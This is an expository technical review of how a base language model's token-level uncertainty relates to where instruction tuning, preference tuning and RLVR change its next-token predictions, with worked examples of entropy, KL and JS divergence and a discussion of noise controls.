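# Token-level uncertainty as a guide to where alignment changes a language model

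## How a base model and its aligned version are compared token by token

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution, and each place in the text where the model produces a distribution is called a position. A sampling rule picks a token from the distribution, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

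Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues documents fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions, as *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) observes. Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning makes it favour answers that people judge better, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. "Aligned" is a loose term, and *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses it mainly for the ability to follow instructions, not for conformity with human values.

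A base model and its aligned version normally share a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same prompt and partial answer and compare their distributions for the next token. Lin and colleagues did this for chat models and found that both models ranked the same token first at most positions. The base model's own uncertainty is the leading candidate for predicting where the two will differ.

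### Two measures of uncertainty

Predictive entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A distribution that splits evenly between two tokens, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while a distribution of (0.99, 0.01) has 0.056. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of choices, 2 for the first distribution and about 1.06 for the second. Yang, Li and Holtzman apply the same conversion to the average entropy along a response in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) and call the result the branching factor.

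Top-1 probability, the probability of the single most likely token, is easier to obtain than entropy and usually gives a similar picture. It can mislead, though, because a threshold on it treats two positions with the same top-1 probability alike, however the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 nats if one other token holds the other half, but 4.15 nats, or about 63 effective choices, if a thousand other tokens share it equally.

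Studies also differ in how much of the distribution's tail they keep when computing entropy. Yang and colleagues keep only the most likely tokens that together cover 90% of the probability, so a distribution of (0.99, 0.01) has zero entropy. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of RLVR, uses the full distribution. Absolute entropy values from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even where the trends are.

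### Two measures of distance

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when the distributions p and q are equal and has no upper limit. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that p sometimes produces. Its value also depends on the order of the two distributions. If the base model's distribution is (0.5, 0.5) and the aligned model's is (0.99, 0.01), KL(base ‖ aligned) is 1.61 nats, because half the time the base model picks a token to which the aligned model gives only 1% probability. KL(aligned ‖ base) is only 0.64 nats, because the aligned model nearly always picks a token that the base model also found likely. A paper that reports "the KL" without its direction is therefore ambiguous, in this example by a factor of about 2.5.

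JS divergence (Jensen–Shannon) removes the direction by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same pair is 0.19, and its maximum is log 2, or 0.693. Meng and colleagues chose it over KL because it is symmetric, because its cap keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average, and because it stays finite after truncation has set some probabilities to zero. All of these formulas work on any next-token distribution, including the provisional ones that the logit lens reads from a model's middle layers.

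### The claim and its four cases

The comparison tests whether a base model and its aligned version diverge mainly where the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues apply this idea by letting a base model write and having a small aligned model supply the next word wherever the base model's top-1 probability falls below a threshold. Each position falls into one of four cases.

| | Prediction unchanged | Prediction changed |
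|---|---|---|
| **Base model confident** | What the claim leads one to expect | Evidence against the claim |
| **Base model uncertain** | Compatible with the claim, but a false alarm for anyone using uncertainty as a detector | What the claim leads one to expect |

Only positions where the base model is confident but training changes the token can refute the claim that alignment mainly changes uncertain positions. How many it would take depends on what "mainly" means. In a hypothetical response of 1,000 positions, the base model is confident at 900, and training changes 5% of those, or 45. It is uncertain at the other 100, and training changes 40% of those, or 40. An uncertain position is then eight times as likely to change as a confident one, yet more than half of all the changes fall on confident positions. The claim is true of this response if "mainly" refers to the rate of change, but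 false if it refers to the share of all changes, so a study has to report both.

The closest published match to this table comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the positions in a student's own text by the student's entropy and by its KL divergence from the teacher. Positions where the student was confident and the teacher disagreed made up only 3–15% of the total, but training on such positions alone, fewer than 10% of all tokens, nearly matched training on everything. *TIP* also proves that any score that starts from zero and rises with entropy must give near-zero weight to every confident position, whether or not the teacher agrees. The proof is short and close to a truism, but it shows that no threshold on entropy can separate "confident and kept" from "confident and changed". The percentages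 don't carry over to alignment, because a student and its teacher are separate models, often of very different sizes, while a base model has more in common with its aligned version.

### Whose text, and whose uncertainty

Both models score the same text, so researchers must choose which model writes it. Most studies use the aligned model's answers. Meng and colleagues say this measures how the base model would have to adapt to produce such text itself. Using the base model's text instead measures where the aligned model would depart from what the base model writes on its own. But if the base model starts listing invented questions, the comparison covers positions that an aligned model's answer would never reach.

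The source of the text can also change the measured uncertainty. Yang and colleagues kept the model fixed but replaced the start of its context with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model conditioned on its own output. Unfamiliar text can thus raise a model's entropy for reasons unrelated to the particular position. In Meng and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning comparison, the changed positions clustered where base entropy was high, but they caution that this may be partly because fine-tuned answers are unusual for the base model throughout. Text from another model can also lower uncertainty. When Yang and colleagues let a small chat model supply occasional words to a large base model, mostly near the start of the answer, the base model's branching factor fell quickly.

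Which model wrote the text may matter less for RLVR. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base models' answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competition with answers by their RLVR-trained versions. Entropy and KL divergence each had nearly identical histograms on the two sets of answers.

The result of the comparison can depend on which model's entropy is used. Yang and colleagues found that aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models, and that at the start of a response the branching factor could drop from 12 to 1.2, which is a drop in entropy from about 2.5 nats to 0.2. If training changed the prediction at one of those opening positions, the position would count as uncertain under the base model's entropy, which supports the claim, but as confident under the aligned model's,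 which seems to refute it. The claim concerns the base model, whose entropy can be measured before any alignment training and so could be used to forecast the changes. The aligned model's entropy is partly a result of that training. Some papers report both entropies, but the two can't be used to answer the same question.

### What counts as a change

The simplest criterion is whether the two models' most likely tokens differ. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) measures agreement instead, counting two models as aligned at a position if the second would greedily choose the first one's token given the first one's text so far. Lin and colleagues introduced a graded criterion based on how the base model ranks the aligned model's top token. They call the position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

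Researchers still use those ranks. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), one of the trained models had 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted. Training therefore changed about 21% of positions if measured by disagreement, but 5.5% if measured by rank. These figures differ by a factor of almost four, even though the models and text are the same.

KL and JS divergence compare the models' whole distributions, and counting changes with them requires a threshold. The signed log-probability difference is the aligned model's log-probability for one particular token minus the base model's. It is positive if training made that token more likely and negative if less likely. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) divides the KL at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies, which ranks changes at confident positions higher.

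Three invented positions, each with only two possible tokens, show how far these measures can part.

| | A near-tie flips | A near-tie settles | A near-certainty reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Aligned model | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) |
| Disagreement | yes | no | yes |
| Base rank of aligned top token | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| KL(aligned ‖ base), nats | 0.02 | 0.62 | 4.50 |
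| Signed difference, aligned top token | 0.20 | 0.66 | 4.60 |
| KL ÷ sum of entropies | 0.015 | 0.82 | 40 |

Counting disagreements gives the trivial flip in the first column the same weight as the complete reversal in the third, and it misses the change in the second column, where the KL is about thirty times that of the first. The count is also biased towards uncertain positions, because a tiny change in probability is enough to flip a near-tie. The rank criterion classes the third column as "marginal" because the new top token was already ranked second, however small its probability. Rank alone is therefore not a reliable way to find confident predictions that training overturned.

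*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that the histogram of the signed difference had a tail on one side for text by the base model and on the opposite side for text by the RLVR model, while entropy and KL did not separate the two kinds of text. Some of that separation follows from the definition. At a given position, the signed difference averages KL(aligned ‖ base) over tokens that the aligned model samples and −KL(base ‖ aligned) over tokens that the base model samples, so the first average cannot be negative and the second cannot be positive. The tails alone are therefore weak evidence that the signed difference finds the changes that matter.

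### Adding up over a whole response

KL divergence has a property that makes it the natural currency for totals. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log-ratio between two models. Averaging that sum over responses from the first model gives the chain rule, here with A for the aligned model and B for the base model, on a fixed prompt:

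$$\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim A}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(A(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,B(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence between two models over whole responses equals the expected sum of their divergences at each position, provided the partial responses are sampled from the model named first in the divergence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the result for responses of varying length. To calculate KL(aligned ‖ base) over whole responses this way, the text must therefore come from the aligned model, not the base model.

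Nobody can compute the left-hand side directly because it sums over infinitely many strings. A common way to estimate it is to sample responses from A and average their log-ratios, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate can be negative, even though KL never is. They instead use the chain rule, computing the exact KL at every position in each sampled response and adding up the results. This gives the same answer on average, with no more variance and usually less.

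The JS divergences at each token do not sum to the JS divergence between the two models' whole responses. Ten positions at 0.1 each sum to 1, but the divergence between whole responses cannot exceed 0.693. Meng and colleagues show that an exact decomposition needs a version of JS divergence that weights the two models unequally, depending on how likely each was to have produced the text so far.

A statement that alignment changes "only a few tokens" can leave out much of the divergence, because under the chain rule small shifts at many positions add up. Suppose 1,000 positions in a response each shift by 0.002 nats, for a total of 2 nats, and 10 positions each shift by 0.3, for a total of 3. An analyst who counts only shifts above 0.1 nats will correctly report that about 1% of positions changed, but will miss 40% of the divergence. The small shifts alone would make a typical response from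 the aligned model about seven times as probable under that model as under the base model. Only experiments can show whether they change anything a reader would notice. Meng and colleagues derive a related bound for text that mixes two models. If the second model takes over wherever the KL between them exceeds a threshold ε, the mixture's remaining divergence from the second model is at most ε times the expected number of positions left to the first. For a long response, this bound can be large even when ε is small.

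### Scoring uncertainty as a detector

Once a study has fixed its definitions, it can evaluate uncertainty as a detector of shifted positions by measuring recall, the share of shifted positions that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged positions that are shifted. Fei and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 on the base model's top-1 probability caught over 80% of shifted positions while flagging 11% of all positions. Recall is therefore over 80%, but precision also depends on how common shifts are. At 80% recall, if 6 in every 100 positions were shifted, the detector would catch 4.8 of them with 11 flags, for a precision of about 44%.

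AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates changed positions from unchanged ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random changed position scores higher than a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three changed positions have base entropies of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1 nats, and four unchanged ones have 1.5, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The changed position has the higher entropy in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

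AUROC does not depend on how rare changes are, which helps when comparing studies but can make a detector look better than it is in use. The detector in the example above has 80% recall and raises false alarms on about 6.6% of unchanged positions. If changed positions fall from 6 in 100 to 1 in 100, its AUROC stays the same, but its precision drops from 44% to about 11%. AUROC also weighs every changed position equally. If 95 of 100 changed positions score above all the unchanged ones and the other five score below them all, the AUROC is 0.95, whether those five are commas or the opening words of refusals.

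## Why, in theory, training changes uncertain predictions more than confident ones

Two calculations suggest that alignment training should change most of a base model's confident predictions only slightly. The first finds the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model. The second measures how strongly training acts to change the prediction at each position. Neither rules out large changes at confident positions, and both also apply to changes unrelated to alignment, such as those caused by rounding error.

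### What a penalised reward aims for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually combines a reward with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. At a single position, it seeks the distribution p that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[A(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here p_ref is the starting model's distribution, taken below to be the base model's. A(a) is the advantage of token a, meaning the expected gain from choosing a at this position over letting the base model choose. The constant β sets the price of drifting. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) gives the unique solution to a token-by-token objective of this kind:

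$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{A(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The proof is short. As *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) shows, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*), which is largest exactly when p equals p*.

Under this formula, a reward multiplies the probability a token already had, so a rare token needs a very large multiplier to matter. For small changes, the resulting divergence is approximately

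$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A)}{2\beta^2}$$

The variance weights each token by its base probability. If the base model gives its top token probability 1 − ε and no two advantages differ by more than R, the variance is at most εR², so it is close to zero when the base model is nearly certain.

A position with only two possible tokens shows how this works and where it fails. Only the difference between their advantages matters, so let A/β be the favoured token's advantage minus the other's, divided by β.

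| Base probability of favoured token | After training, A/β = 2 | KL(aligned ‖ base), nats | After training, A/β = 10 | KL(aligned ‖ base), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | above 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 6.4 |

The even split moves about 40 times as far as the confident position under the weaker reward, but under the stronger one the confident position moves about nine times as far as the even split. The order can reverse because the KL has a higher cap when the favored token starts out unlikely. A token that starts at 0.5 can at most double its probability, which caps the KL at log 2, or 0.69, while one that starts at 0.001 can become a thousand times more likely, which puts the cap at 6.9.

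Once A/β passes about 5.2, the KL divergence is larger at the confident position than at the even split, but the confident position's top token changes only when A/β exceeds 6.9. Between those values, the largest divergence is at a confident position where the two models still agree on the top token, so counting top-token disagreements would miss it.

The variance formula is too inaccurate to use with rewards this strong. Even at A/β = 2, it gives 0.5 and 0.002 nats, while the true values are 0.33 and 0.008 nats.

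So the prediction depends on how large advantages are, relative to β, at positions where the base model is sure. *Controlled Decoding* notes that its token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a matching result for whole trajectories, where a token's advantage includes the effect of everything that follows, and the log-ratio of the optimal model's probability to the reference model's recovers that advantage exactly. A word that decides whether a response earns its reward could therefore have a very large advantage, while a choice between synonyms would have almost none. The formula gives no reason to think the decisive words are the ones the base model was unsure of.

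### How hard training pushes on each position

Training may stop well short of its optimum, and supervised fine-tuning has no reward to optimise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, instead study how the model changes during training. They aim to explain shallow safety alignment, the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few tokens of a response, but their argument is about confidence in general.

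Lyu and colleagues assume that once a response is under way, its continuation is nearly certain under the base model. For any ε > 0, however small, there is a number of tokens t_c after which the base model gives the next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. They call this assumption autoregressive consistency.

The next step concerns the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. Its Jacobian J is a matrix that records how much each probability moves when each logit moves. The eigenvalues of J lie between 0 and 1, so

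$$\|J\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}(J^2)\le \mathrm{tr}(J)=1-\sum_v p(v)^2\le 1-(1-\epsilon)^2<2\epsilon$$

The Jacobian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.5 for a distribution of (0.5, 0.5) and about 0.02 for (0.99, 0.01). The same small change in the logits therefore moves the probabilities about 25 times less at the confident position. Lyu and colleagues bound this norm by √(2ε), but a tighter bound is possible. The Jacobian has no negative eigenvalues, so its norm cannot exceed its trace, which is below 2ε.

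If the logits also change at a rate of at most C as the model's weights change, then by the chain rule the gradient of the late probabilities is below C√(2ε). Supervised fine-tuning divides the gradient of the target token's probability by that probability, which hardly changes the gradient at late positions because the probability there is above 1 − ε. Late positions therefore contribute little to the first training step. Lyu and colleagues find that the same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, because DPO's extra weighting factor is a constant ½ when training starts.

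Their theorem extends this to K steps of gradient descent. Each step may erode the model's certainty a little, and they track how far that erosion can go. If G is the largest gradient along the way and α a constant that depends on how smooth the model is, no late distribution moves by more than ε₂ as long as the learning rate η satisfies

$$\eta\le\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\epsilon_2}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G}$$

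This condition can be rewritten in terms of s = ηKG, the greatest total distance the weights can travel. The bound on late change then becomes ε₂ = α²s² + 2αs√ε. When the base model is almost certain, the second term is close to zero and the change can grow only with the square of the distance, whereas at an uncertain position it can grow in proportion to the distance. The bound therefore protects confident predictions in a short training run, but the guarantee weakens as training goes on. It is also only an upper limit on late changes, and Lyu and colleagues assume that the early positions do change.

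Their measurements support the assumption only loosely. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful response, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each next token. The average rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and describe the result as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption. But with ε = 0.5, their limit on the Jacobian's norm is 1, which every possible distribution satisfies, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a position with that average probability. It still covers near-certain positions, and an average around 0.5 can include many of them.

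A more serious restriction is that, in supervised fine-tuning, a confident prediction gets a small gradient only when the training target agrees with it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e, where e is 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere. If a base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the target is the likelier token, the gradient is (−0.01, 0.01), with a length of 0.014. If the target is the other token, the gradient is (0.99, −0.99), with a length of 1.4, which is a hundred times greater and about double the 0.71 of an even split. The Jacobian is equally small in both cases, but in the second, differentiating the loss divides by the target probability of 0.01, which cancels the effect of the small Jacobian.

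Confidence therefore protects a prediction from change only when the training data agree with it. Lyu and colleagues assume this agreement when they require the base model to expect the token that appears in the training response.

### When the data contradict a sure prediction

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, study the opposite situation, which they call a confident conflict, where the model has low entropy but gives the target a low probability. In their example, a model would call an object a "ball" but has to learn the label "truncated icosahedron". When they plotted entropy against target probability, they found a visible cluster of such tokens in supervised data written by people or by a stronger model, but not in text sampled from the model itself.

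They suspected these tokens of causing catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities while learning a new task. In a pilot experiment, they removed the loss at tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, and forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks. They then replaced the cut-off with a continuous weight, multiplying the loss at each token by the model's entropy over its 20 most likely tokens, divided by log 20 so that the weight ranges from 0 to 1. This removes almost all the loss where the model is confident and keeps most of it where the model is very uncertain.

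Diao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, medicine and tool use. The general score averages three benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and language understanding.

| Starting model and task | Task score: start → ordinary / weighted | General score: start → ordinary / weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 → 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 → 76.5 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 → 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 → 81.6 / 83.7 |
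| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 → 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 → 70.6 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 → 73.6 / 73.7 | 86.1 → 81.3 / 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 → 61.4 / 60.8 | 81.1 → 74.8 / 77.5 |

The weighted loss kept most of the gain on the new task, except in tool use, where it kept a third, and it reduced the loss in general performance in every row. The training curves are the best evidence of where training changes a model. Ordinary fine-tuning drove the loss on low-entropy, conflicting tokens towards zero, so the model learned to predict tokens it had initially given very low probability. With the entropy weight, the loss on those tokens stayed roughly level.

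Like any score based on entropy alone, this weight does not distinguish conflicts from confirmed predictions. It still works because confirmed predictions already produce almost no gradient.

Some of the conflicts seem to be worth learning. When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the mathematics score fell to 65.60, below both the 69.27 of the weighted method and the 68.3 the model started with. They conclude that confident conflicts carry signals the model needs. The gradient calculation fits that reading, because the other discarded tokens, which the model already confidently predicted, would have taught it little. But those tokens may also have kept sound predictions in place while the rest of the training changed the shared weights, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Diao and colleagues also warn against using their method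 to correct outdated facts or confident errors, where the purpose is to override the model. That warning could apply to much of alignment, wherever the base model is sure of something its developers don't want.

All of these models had already gone through post-training, so their confidence differs from a base model's, but the gradient arithmetic is the same for both.

### Why a model's own samples rarely contradict it

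On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just sampled, so a reward can directly reinforce only tokens that the model has tried. When the model is confident in one token and the reward favors another, the model rarely samples the favored token. A token with probability 0.001 appears in only 0.8% of batches of eight samples, while at an even split between two tokens, both appear in 99% of batches. At a position with two possible tokens, the gradient on a token's logit, averaged over samples, is p(1 − p) times the difference in advantage, where p is the token's probability. That factor is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.001 for the rare token, so the gradient is about 250 times smaller for the same difference in advantage.

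This slows the change but doesn't prevent it. A thousand such batches would contain the rare token about eight times, and a large advantage could then start to raise its probability. *Sparse but Critical* found that RLVR overrides some confident predictions.

The training signal also affects how often unlikely tokens become the model's top choice. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt, with a variant of RLVR that reverses the signals from a teacher. Where the JS divergence from the base model exceeded 0.1, the variant raised tokens with a base probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as GRPO did.

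### How much of the pattern is mechanical

Two nearly tied tokens can switch order even if no reward favors the change. Reversing the order of tokens with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 takes a change of 0.05 in the gap between their logits, compared with 4.6 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose a disturbance adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logit. Considering only the top two tokens, the near-tie flips 47% of the time and the near-certain prediction about four times in a hundred billion. A modest disturbance will therefore produce disagreements mainly at uncertain positions, whatever its cause.

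Changing the batch size is an almost pure example of a small numerical change, because processing a text alongside others instead of alone changes the order of some arithmetic operations, and so the rounding. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), moving from a batch of 1 to a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions with the smallest logit gaps. Repeating the run with a batch of 1 changed no top tokens.

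Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, is a larger disturbance. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared 8-bit and simulated 4-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B at 36,724 positions in answers to school mathematics problems. The two versions had different top tokens at 3.79% of positions. Entropy separated those positions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93, and the gap between the two largest logits did so with an AUROC of 0.96. The 15% of positions with the highest entropy included 78% of those where the top token differed.

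Those figures are close to *Nudging*'s result for alignment, in which flagging 11% of positions identified over 80% of the shifted ones. The studies are not strictly comparable, because *Nudging* did not count every disagreement as a shift, and Khan and colleagues measured entropy in the 4-bit model rather than the original. Still, rounding error alone can make uncertainty look like an excellent detector of changed predictions, so a high score does not show that alignment has any special relation to uncertainty.

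Rounding can even concentrate changes at the start of a response. When Khan and colleagues let the 4-bit model write freely, its answer first differed from the 8-bit model's at a median position of 2. If flips occurred at a uniform rate of 3.79%, the median would be about 18.

Measuring KL instead of disagreement leaves the same problem. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the approximation that a small change Δz in the logits produces a KL of ½Var(Δz), with the variance taken under the original model. Setting Δz = A/β gives the variance formula for a penalised reward. The approximation holds whatever caused the change in logits, so random noise also produces a small KL wherever one token dominates.

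Noise can also appear to affect meaningful words selectively. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit model with its full-precision original on mathematics problems and found the highest average KL at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". In *ReQAT* (2026), noise added only at high-entropy tokens changed connecting phrases and general wording. So if a study finds that base and aligned models differ mostly in connectives and style, random noise could produce the same pattern.

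How well noise explains the pattern depends on how large the noise is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that two unrelated kinds of quantisation both changed about 40% of tokens, and proposes that once a disturbance is large enough, disagreement levels off at a rate set by the text's logit gaps. In Felicio's much larger set of experiments, 2-bit weights flipped 94–100% of top tokens, which counts against a general ceiling near 40%. Confident predictions are also not always the most stable. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) found that in a quantised model of protein sequences, probability moved away from the original model's preferred tokens, especially where that model had been most confident.

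### A control that could separate alignment from noise

To show that alignment does more than disturb the base model, a study needs to compare the aligned model with a second copy of the base model, altered in a way unrelated to alignment. Both should have the same average KL from the base model on the same text. If alignment specifically targets uncertain positions, the aligned model's changes should be more concentrated there than the copy's. If alignment specifically overrides confident predictions, the aligned model should flip more of them than the copy does. No published comparison of base and aligned models appears to have included this control for next-token predictions.

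Across 372 altered copies of language models, Felicio found that compression narrowed small gaps between the two leading tokens about as often as it widened them, much as random noise would. Felicio also added Gaussian noise to the original model's logits, scaled to match the observed KL. This simulation needs only the base model's distributions, so researchers could apply it to existing alignment comparisons with little effort. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general and says that it "must be checked, not assumed".

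The closest existing control is for changes in weights rather than tokens. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned small models on instructions, Wikipedia, code and Wikipedia text with shuffled words. He also ran DPO twice on the same pairs of responses, once with the real preferences and once with half of the labels swapped at random. The model trained on real labels chose the preferred answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the control did so in 51%, about chance. Yet the two changes to the weights were the same size and almost the same shape, and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two ordinary DPO runs with different random seeds. In this one small model, then, most of the change DPO made to the weights had little to do with the preferences it learned. Comparing the outputs of Altaf's controls could show whether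 the same is true of the tokens DPO changed.

Altaf's results also show why the control should match on KL rather than on the size of the weight change. The real post-training update raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B's base model on school mathematics from 59.5% to 64.5%. Adding random noise of the same size instead cut accuracy to 4–5%, and almost any training would look precise compared with a control that badly damaged.

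Even if noise and alignment flipped exactly the same positions, they might not produce the same tokens. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, tested this with prompts unrelated to programming. On each prompt, the original model was almost evenly split between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie". They recorded which word was chosen by a version further trained on code, and trained a fresh copy of the original on 5,664 of these choices. The copy solved 51.2% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, against 45.9% for a control. The control was trained on the same words, but they were reassigned among the prompts in a way that kept the number of disagreements with the original model the same.

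Near-ties between tokens were easy to flip, but which way they flipped carried information about the training. The effect was clearest in one family of code-trained models, and for three other models the confidence intervals included zero. Even so, the result shows that a control that only counts flips, or only records where they occur, could mistake a real effect of training for noise.

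## Where instruction and preference tuning change the next token in chat models

Lin and colleagues were the first to look closely at where tuning changes a chat model. They compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a base model and its aligned version. Llama-2-Chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Vicuna (built on Llama-2) and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning. The aligned model answered each instruction by choosing its most likely token at every step, and Lin and colleagues recorded how highly the base model ranked that token.

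Over 1,000 instructions, Llama-2's base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions (unshifted), second or third at 14.5% (marginal) and lower at 7.8% (shifted). Across the three model pairs, the shifted share was between about 5% and 8%. At the Llama-2 rates, a 300-token answer would still have about 67 positions where the two models' top tokens differ, about 23 of them shifted.

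### Which tokens shift, and when

Many of the most frequently shifted tokens set the style of an answer. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" open it politely, "Here" and "1" start a list, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", introduces a closing reminder. Others, such as "sorry", "cannot", "However" and "Instead", belong to refusals and warnings. Factual words mostly did not shift. In a sample answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model, given the chat model's preceding words, ranked "Chihuahua" first, and it also ranked the dog's weight and length first. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

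But a list of the most frequently shifted tokens is bound to favour style, because a word like "however" can shift in hundreds of answers, while a corrected date or surname shifts once and never makes the list. It is also hard to call refusal words stylistic, since "cannot" may determine whether a user gets an answer at all.

The shifts were largest at the start of the response. Averaged over the 1,000 answers, KL divergence fell along the response, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose, coming close to 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth position, the chat model's token had an average rank better than fifth in the base model. Some of this convergence may come from the text, because at the hundredth token the base model is conditioned on 99 tokens of a chat model's prose and can continue in the same style. The averages at late positions also cover only the longer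 answers.

### How well the base model's confidence finds the shifts

Fei and colleagues related the shifts to the base model's uncertainty, which Lin and colleagues had not done. They used the same ranking method on larger models (Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B), each with its aligned version. They took 200 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and just-eval-instruct (Lin and colleagues' set of open-ended instructions).

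In a comparison of Llama-2-70B and its chat version on GSM8K, the chat model preferred a different token over 90% of the time at positions where the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1.

Disagreement above 90% is unsurprising at positions where the base model's top token has probability below 0.1, because a random draw from the base model's own distribution would also differ from that token more than 90% of the time. So would a human author's next word if the base model were well calibrated for that author's text, meaning that tokens it gives a 10% probability appear about 10% of the time. Fei and colleagues also connect their result to calibration. Tuning clearly changed something, since two identical models would never disagree about the top token, but any text within the base model's range would show disagreement that rises as the model's confidence falls. Disagreement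 of 70% at positions where the base model gave its top token 0.6 would be much better evidence that tuning had targeted those positions.

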